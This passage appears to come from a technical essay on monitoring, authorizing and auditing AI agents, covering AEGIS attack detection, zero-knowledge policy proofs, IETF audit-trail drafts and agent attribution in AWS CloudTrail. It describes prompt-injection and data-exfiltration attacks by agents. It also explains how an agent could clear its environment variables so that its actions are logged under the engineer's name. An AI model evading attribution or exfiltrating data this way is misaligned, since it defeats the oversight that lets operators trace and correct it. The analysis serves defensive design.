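|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a shared research file | A forbidden file path and an unapproved network address | 68 bytes |
| Hostile text left in a temporary folder by another user's job | An unapproved network address | 50 bytes |
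| A compromised tool | Access to a sensitive file, followed by an attempt to send data out | 519 bytes |
| Two agents cooperating to smuggle data out | A forbidden file path and the link between the agents | 503 bytes |

The median delay was about 500 milliseconds for each attack, mostly because Li and colleagues started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting window. When they lengthened the window to 10 seconds, the delay rose to 5 seconds. The delay would be nearly as long as the window for an attack that began just after a report.

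The small amounts of data are not very reassuring either, because the test attacks had little to send. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry more than 60 megabytes in half a second.

AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions in six workflows, including some actions that came close to their limits. This is a good sign, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, the result would still be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day could trigger dozens of false alarms daily.

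Li and colleagues also removed parts of the detector one at a time in a controlled simulation. Without its signatures of known injection text, AEGIS caught three of the four attacks and missed the compromised tool. Removing any one of three other specialized checks also made it miss one attack, and a policy that covered only file paths caught none.

The 75% figure is awkward for the paper's argument, which favors declared limits over signatures because attackers can disguise known patterns. The signatures are also off by default. They may matter less in practice, because on the real machine the compromised tool also broke rules on sensitive files and outgoing data.

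The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. Monitoring increased the running time by 28% in a worst-case test that only read files, so ordinary programs should slow down much less.

AEGIS assumes that the machine's kernel, the monitor and the cluster's job scheduler can be trusted. That is reasonable for a research center that controls them and wants to police its own agents. The payment server's operator has no such reason to trust the buyer's monitors in Azure, since a dishonest company could change them and still send a signed "compliant" verdict every second.

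AEGIS doesn't run the monitor in an attested confidential VM, which is where MITRE's framework puts its appraiser. Doing so would help, but even an uncompromised monitor would detect only encrypted data going to an approved address, which wouldn't reveal whether the laptops cost 900 euros or 1,249.

### Proving that one request fits a policy

The buyer's company may not want to share its monitoring records or internal limits with a supplier's payment server. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose a zero-knowledge proof instead. The agent would prove that a request satisfies a policy while keeping some of the facts behind the decision secret. For instance, it could prove that a payment fits the department's remaining budget without revealing the budget.

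Evidence about an agent can establish three separate things. Identity binding shows which agent is asking. Request binding shows that the exact request satisfies the policy. Execution binding shows that the machine then carried out that same request. An agent can have a valid identity and still make a forbidden request, or obtain approval for one payment and attempt another.

The payment server would see the agent's public identifier $id$, a hash of the request $h_q$, a hash of the circumstances $h_c$, the policy's identifier, a unique number and a time. The proof shows that the agent knows secret values satisfying four conditions:

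$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{agent:}\quad & \mathrm{Commit}(sk, \rho) = id\\
\text{request:}\quad & H(q) = h_q\\
\text{context:}\quad & H(c) = h_c\\
\text{policy:}\quad & P(a, q, c) = 1
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $sk$ is the agent's secret key and $\rho$ is a random value that helps hide it. $q$ is the request, $c$ is the context, such as the state of the current session, and $a$ is the set of private attributes, such as the remaining budget. The policy $P$ returns 1 if it permits the request. Changing the payee would change $h_q$, so the agent couldn't reuse the proof to pay someone else. The payment server must also store the unique numbers it has accepted, or an agent could present the same proof twice.

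A prototype took 352 milliseconds to create an 805-byte proof and 309 milliseconds to verify it. Both times include starting the software from the command line, so verification alone is probably much faster. The prototype ties each proof to an agent and a hash of its plan, and checks a policy built into the proof system. It doesn't cover the context, and changing the policy means rebuilding the system. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also leave delegation chains for future work.

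A more basic problem is that the four conditions do not establish where the private attributes come from. An agent with 10,000 euros left could enter a budget of 100,000 and produce a valid proof. To prevent this, the policy would have to check a signature on the budget, for example one from the company's finance department.

Execution binding remains an unsolved problem because the agent creates the proof before the action takes place. Another agent might spend the rest of the budget first, or the software might carry out a different request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest closing this gap with a TEE or signed records of execution, so a zero-knowledge proof would complement attestation here, not replace it. The gap is smaller when one service both checks the proof and performs the action, as the payment server would, because it can hash the payment it is about to make and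 compare the result with $h_q$.

### Fixed limits, and who writes them

Clever wording doesn't change fixed limits. An attacker can rephrase a hostile instruction until it gets past a filter, but rephrasing can't add an unapproved supplier to the approved list. Li and colleagues make this argument for AEGIS, and Omega's results support it, since the rules held even when hostile text fooled the model nearly every time.

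A fixed rule also gives the same answer each time, and an outsider can read it, test it and compare its hash with that of an approved version. An outsider can hash a classifier such as Llama Guard too, but can't tell from its weights which unsafe messages it will miss. Fixed limits are the better main defense for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Classifiers are still useful for harms that are hard to define in a rule, such as a misleading message.

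The main objection is that these guarantees are only as good as the written policy. Li and colleagues concede that if a profile leaves out a resource or sets a limit too loosely, the actions it fails to rule out don't count as violations. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández warn that a proof can be valid even if the policy behind it is badly encoded.

For example, a rule printed in Bodea and colleagues' paper is meant to stop an agent from buying two guitars, but it allows the function `buy_item` and limits the number of calls to `but_item`. Since `but_item` doesn't exist, its count would stay at zero and the agent could buy any number of guitars. This is presumably a misprint, since the rule worked in their tests. But if someone had deployed the printed version, Omega would have hashed it correctly and applied it to every call, and the attestation report would have been accurate.

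Writing good rules for every task takes a lot of work, so several systems automate it. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes GuardAgent, which generates checking code, and ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents. In AEGIS, a language model can derive a profile from a description of the agent's task. This saves time, but it means a language model sets the limits that are supposed to hold when a language model fails. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review the profile when the stakes are high.

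The reviewer also needs to know what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool can read or send, the recipients, and the changes it can make elsewhere. A policy engine could compare a contract with the policy before allowing a call. If the payment server began sharing order details with an advertising company, its contract would have to change, or the engine would keep approving calls based on an outdated description.

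Even a careful reviewer faces the same trade-off as with price limits, because stricter rules also block some good purchases. The buyer's company could test a draft policy on last year's orders to see what it would have blocked. This would quickly reveal rules that are too strict, but would be less likely to reveal rules that are too loose, because last year's orders probably include few attacks.

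## Reconstructing who authorized an action

Some bad purchases will get past any policy, and someone will then have to find out how they got through. The buyer's company, the price-comparison agent's operator, the supplier and the payment company each keep their own logs. The payment company's log might contain only "payment executed", with no record of the buyer's instruction or the agents in between.

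*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an IETF draft, proposes a way to join such logs into one record that links what the user asked for, who delegated to whom, which permissions applied, and what the agents did. Auditors use this record afterwards, so the draft does not cover live monitoring of the kind AEGIS does.

### Records and the context that joins them

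The draft has four types of record. Its main example is a flight booking, in which a user's agent works through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent:

| Record | Contents | Example from the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The user's agent authorizes the agency's agent to book |
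| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The airline issues a ticket |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as an approval or a revocation | The user approves a higher price |

The last type is there because an agent's permissions can change during a task. An agent that manages a company's orders for several weeks may gain and lose permissions many times. To find out what it was allowed to do at 14:03 last Tuesday, the auditor starts from the first grant and applies each change up to that time in order.

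Every request between the parties also carries an "audit context", which each party copies into its records. A record of the ticket might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-3",
  "trace_id": "trip-81",
  "parent_id": "del-2",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-123" },
  "action": { "operation": "issue_ticket" },
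  "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "user-agent", "agency-agent", "airline-agent"]
}
```

The `trace_id` is the same for the whole booking, and each event's `parent_id` identifies the event that led to it. An auditor who has everyone's records can collect those with the same trace ID and follow the parent IDs back to the user's prompt, without a central service to match them. But if the agency's agent started a new trace ID, the trail would stop at the agency, and the auditor would have to ask the agency for the rest.

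The field names are placeholders, and the draft still has some inconsistencies that would matter in a dispute. In its overview, agents write the action records, but a later passage calls for the service to record the request as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent". The sample action record has no field for who wrote it. The text also makes the user the subject (`sub`) of every token issued for the task, but the sample token puts the agent there.

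### Which agent bought the wrong ticket

In the flight case, the user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user wants a refund but can't tell whether their own agent, the agency's agent or the airline's agent is at fault.

With joined records, an auditor can check each handover. Let $r_i$ be the request that agent $i$ received and $s_i$ the request it passed on:

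$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{delivery:}\quad & s_i = r_{i+1}\\
\text{faithfulness:}\quad & s_i \text{ is a reasonable way to carry out } r_i
\end{aligned}
$$

Software can check delivery by comparing hashes. Faithfulness usually takes a person's judgment, because the requests may be in ordinary language. The records could point to different culprits:

| What the records show | Probable source of the error |
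|---|---|
| The user's agent asked the agency for "the first available flight" | The user's agent, which dropped "cheap" |
| The agency's agent received "cheapest fare" and ordered business class | The agency's agent |
| The airline's agent received an order for economy and issued a business-class ticket | The airline's agent |
| The agency recorded an order for economy, but the airline recorded an order for business class | Unclear: one record is wrong, or something changed the order on the way |

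In the last case, the dispute is easier to settle if the agency's agent signs each order it sends. The airline can then produce the signed order for business class, and the agency can no longer plausibly deny sending it. Signatures on each company's own records don't help much, because either company could have signed a false record.

Sometimes no one is at fault. If only business-class seats were left, the cheapest available fare may have been business class, and all three agents could have passed the request on correctly. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can come from interactions between agents that no single organization's controls can address. A signed mandate with a maximum fare would at least give the auditor a firmer standard than the word "cheap".

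### When an agent keeps its own record

If the agency's agent writes the only record of what it ordered, the agency is both a party to any dispute over the order and the author of the evidence. It could change the record after the user complains, or never record details that hurt its case. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that such records are useful for running a system, but not that they can settle a dispute with an outsider.

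The draft therefore calls for a separate auditing service to put the records in a standard form and sign them with its own key. It also allows a simpler arrangement, in which each agent keeps its own records and sends copies to the agent it is dealing with. The airline would then receive its copy of the agency's records on the day of the booking. According to the draft, this arrangement requires more trust in the agents' operators.

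Attesting the recorder is another option. The draft allows anything from a plain signature by the agent to hardware evidence checked by a verifier, and calls for missing evidence to be recorded too. If the agency's recorder and its signing key are inside a TEE, the user can verify that the approved recording program signed the record, and an employee could no longer quietly edit an entry and sign it again.

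But the recorder can only record what reaches it. If the agency's agent reports that it ordered economy, the attested recorder will sign that statement whether or not it is true. If an employee changes the booking by phone, the recorder may receive nothing to record. Numbering the records would reveal a deleted entry, because its number would be missing, but it would not reveal an event that was never recorded.

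A better check is a record from the other side of the transaction, such as the airline's record of the order it received, whatever the agency's agent reported sending. Kühlewind and Birkholz rely on such corroboration, and concede that their architecture doesn't work against a service that refuses to record what happened. It also doesn't work if the operators in every role collude. In the flight case, the agency and the airline may well share an interest in keeping the fare.

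### Making a record hard to change later

For important actions, the draft adds a transparency log based on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The IETF is developing SCITT mainly so that companies can make lasting, checkable statements about software and other products. For the flight booking, it would work like this:

1. The auditing service signs the record of the order.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and its own registration rules, such as who may submit records.
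3. It adds the record, or a hash of it, to a log that only ever grows, and returns a signed receipt.
4. The auditor later checks the record against the receipt.

These logs commonly use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes the final hash. To prove that one of $n$ entries is in the tree, the service needs to supply only about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

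The agency can't deny that a registered record existed or replace it with a different one, but it could still write anything in the record before registering it. If the agent placed the order at 10:00 and the agency registered a false record at 10:05, the log would preserve the false record.

The draft notes that an agent and its recorder might collude if they run in the same process, and offers an independent recorder or registration in a transparency log as remedies. This seems to overstate what the log can do, because only the independent recorder addresses a record that was false from the start.

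The log's operator might also cheat, for example by showing the user and the airline different versions of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering important records with several transparency services and checking that they agree. They also don't want an auditor to depend on a single attestation verifier. But each extra service adds cost and lets another party see when the user's agent was active.

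### A laptop that reports its own agents

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) gives a working example from Amazon's cloud of how much can depend on an agent's description of itself. Steele wanted AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, to distinguish an engineer's actions from those of an AI agent on the engineer's laptop. Both normally use the same login, so the log shows only the engineer.

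Steele's demonstration relies on the fact that coding agents usually identify themselves to the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets an environment variable called `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, and OpenAI's Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID`. An environment variable is a short piece of text that a program passes to the programs it launches. The attribution then takes four steps:

1. A program on the laptop requests AWS credentials through a small tool that Steele wrote.
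2. The tool looks for these variables and reports any agent and session it finds to an identity provider.
3. The identity provider checks that the report came from an unmodified copy of the tool. Apple's App Attest, new on the Mac with macOS 27, makes such a check possible.
4. The identity provider puts the agent and session in a token, and AWS copies them into CloudTrail.

Steele's sample log entry records the user "aidan", the coding agent "amp", the agent's session, and the laptop's serial number. If a storage bucket disappears, an investigator can use the session to find the conversation in which the agent deleted it. The entry also contains the field `"agent_evidence": "env"`, which is a good idea because it shows that the attribution is based on an environment variable.

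App Attest covers the tool but not the variables the tool reads. An agent could clear those variables and detach the new process from itself, and CloudTrail would then attribute the agent's actions to the engineer, even though the tool was genuine and its signature valid. The same problem arises when an attested recorder receives a false report.

Steele acknowledges this and presents the project more as an operational aid than as a security control. It seems sound for that purpose, since most agents don't hide. But Steele also suggests access rules that let a person open certain files but deny them to an agent acting for that person, which would give an agent a reason to hide. If a hostile web page told the agent to clear its variables first, the agent would get the engineer's wider access, and the log would record its actions under the engineer's name.

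The demonstration does prevent an agent from simply reading a credential that the engineer obtained earlier. It encrypts stored credentials with a key in the Mac's security chip and ties each one to the result of the agent check. Steele also mentions Touch ID as a possible addition, which would be better evidence for sensitive access because a fingerprint shows that a person was present, while a missing variable shows only that no agent identified itself. AI wrote the code and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely, so it is a proof of concept that isn't ready to install across a company.

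### What the records reveal about the user

Records that are better at settling disputes also reveal more about the user. Flanagan gives the example of a traveler whose agent must find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets the traveler to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that somebody visited a few airline sites, while a complete audit trail could include the medical condition, the budget and the interview.

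The same user identifier appears repeatedly in the audit draft's sample records, which illustrates Flanagan's concern about linking a person's activities across services. If the traveler's agents also used that identifier at a pharmacy and a recruitment site, anyone who obtained all three sets of records could combine them. Even if the records contain no names, a shared trace ID reveals roughly how large a task was and which services were involved.

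Kühlewind and Birkholz discuss several protections, and selective disclosure is another. All of them make the auditor's work harder in some way:

| Protection | What it hides | What it costs in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Logging only a hash of the conversation | The user's words | Someone must keep the original, and the log still shows that something happened and when |
| Pairwise identifiers, with a different one for each service | That two services dealt with the same user | Someone must keep a list matching the identifiers |
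| Encrypting chain identifiers for a chosen auditor | The links between records, except from the auditor | The parties must agree on an auditor in advance |
| Replacing the list of agents with a code at a company's boundary | The user and the earlier agents | The company that made the code must explain it |
| Selective disclosure | Any fields the holder leaves out | The holder may leave out the unfavorable ones |

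A plain hash does little to hide a short prompt, because anyone can hash thousands of likely prompts and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the prompt before hashing prevents this. In selective disclosure, the signer hashes each field of a record with its own random value and signs the list of hashes. The holder can later reveal some fields and not others, for example the fare and the date but not a medical condition, and a reader can check the revealed fields against the signature.

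The codes used at company boundaries are the most awkward of these protections in the flight case. Suppose the agency replaces the identities of the user and the user's agent with a code before it contacts the airline, and keeps the only list that explains the code. If the agency made the mistake, the evidence against it depends on a list in its own files. At the time of the booking, the agency could register a hash of the list entry combined with a random value. It couldn't invent a different entry later, though it could still refuse to reveal the real one.

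Flanagan points out that an agent can sometimes prove its authority without revealing the user's identity. The airline has to know who is flying, but the agency's agent doesn't need a name to compare fares and might need only proof that somebody will pay. The user's agent could provide this with a zero-knowledge proof or a token from a payment company that knows who the user is but doesn't tell the agency.

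But when the ticket turns out to be wrong, somebody must be able to connect the payment with the person who gave the instruction. The payment company could keep a record of that connection and disclose it only in a dispute. This is probably the best compromise for ordinary purchases, although it gives the payment company a lot of information and makes its records worth stealing.

### The AUDIT proposal

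Separate companies can join their records only if they use the same format. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session on forming a working group. Kühlewind proposed it with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. They planned to reuse SCITT and existing attestation standards, with additions to HTTP and possibly OAuth to carry the audit context. The only entirely new part would be a data model for the records.

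The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, less than three weeks before it considered agentproto, the proposed group on communication between agents, at its Vienna meeting. AUDIT did get a session at the San Francisco meeting in November, though the IETF barred presentations of draft solutions. The agenda included half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter, and use cases for consumers and for companies that let agents set up cloud services.

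A session like this can show whether people support a new group, but the IETF's leadership decides later whether to create one. The architecture is an individual draft that expires on 11 March 2027. It lists the record formats, the audit context and the rules for using SCITT as work still to do.

### What the law asks for

Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's payment services directive (PSD2) as reasons to make agents' transactions attributable, authorized and auditable. Neither law requires hardware attestation.

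Under PSD2, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's own record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it. An attested log could strengthen the bank's case by showing that nobody had altered the record, but it wouldn't show that the customer had agreed to what the agent bought.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't require anyone to attest those logs, register them with a transparency service or join them with another company's. It doesn't list buying laptops or plane tickets as a high-risk use, so its logging duties might not apply to the flight in this example.
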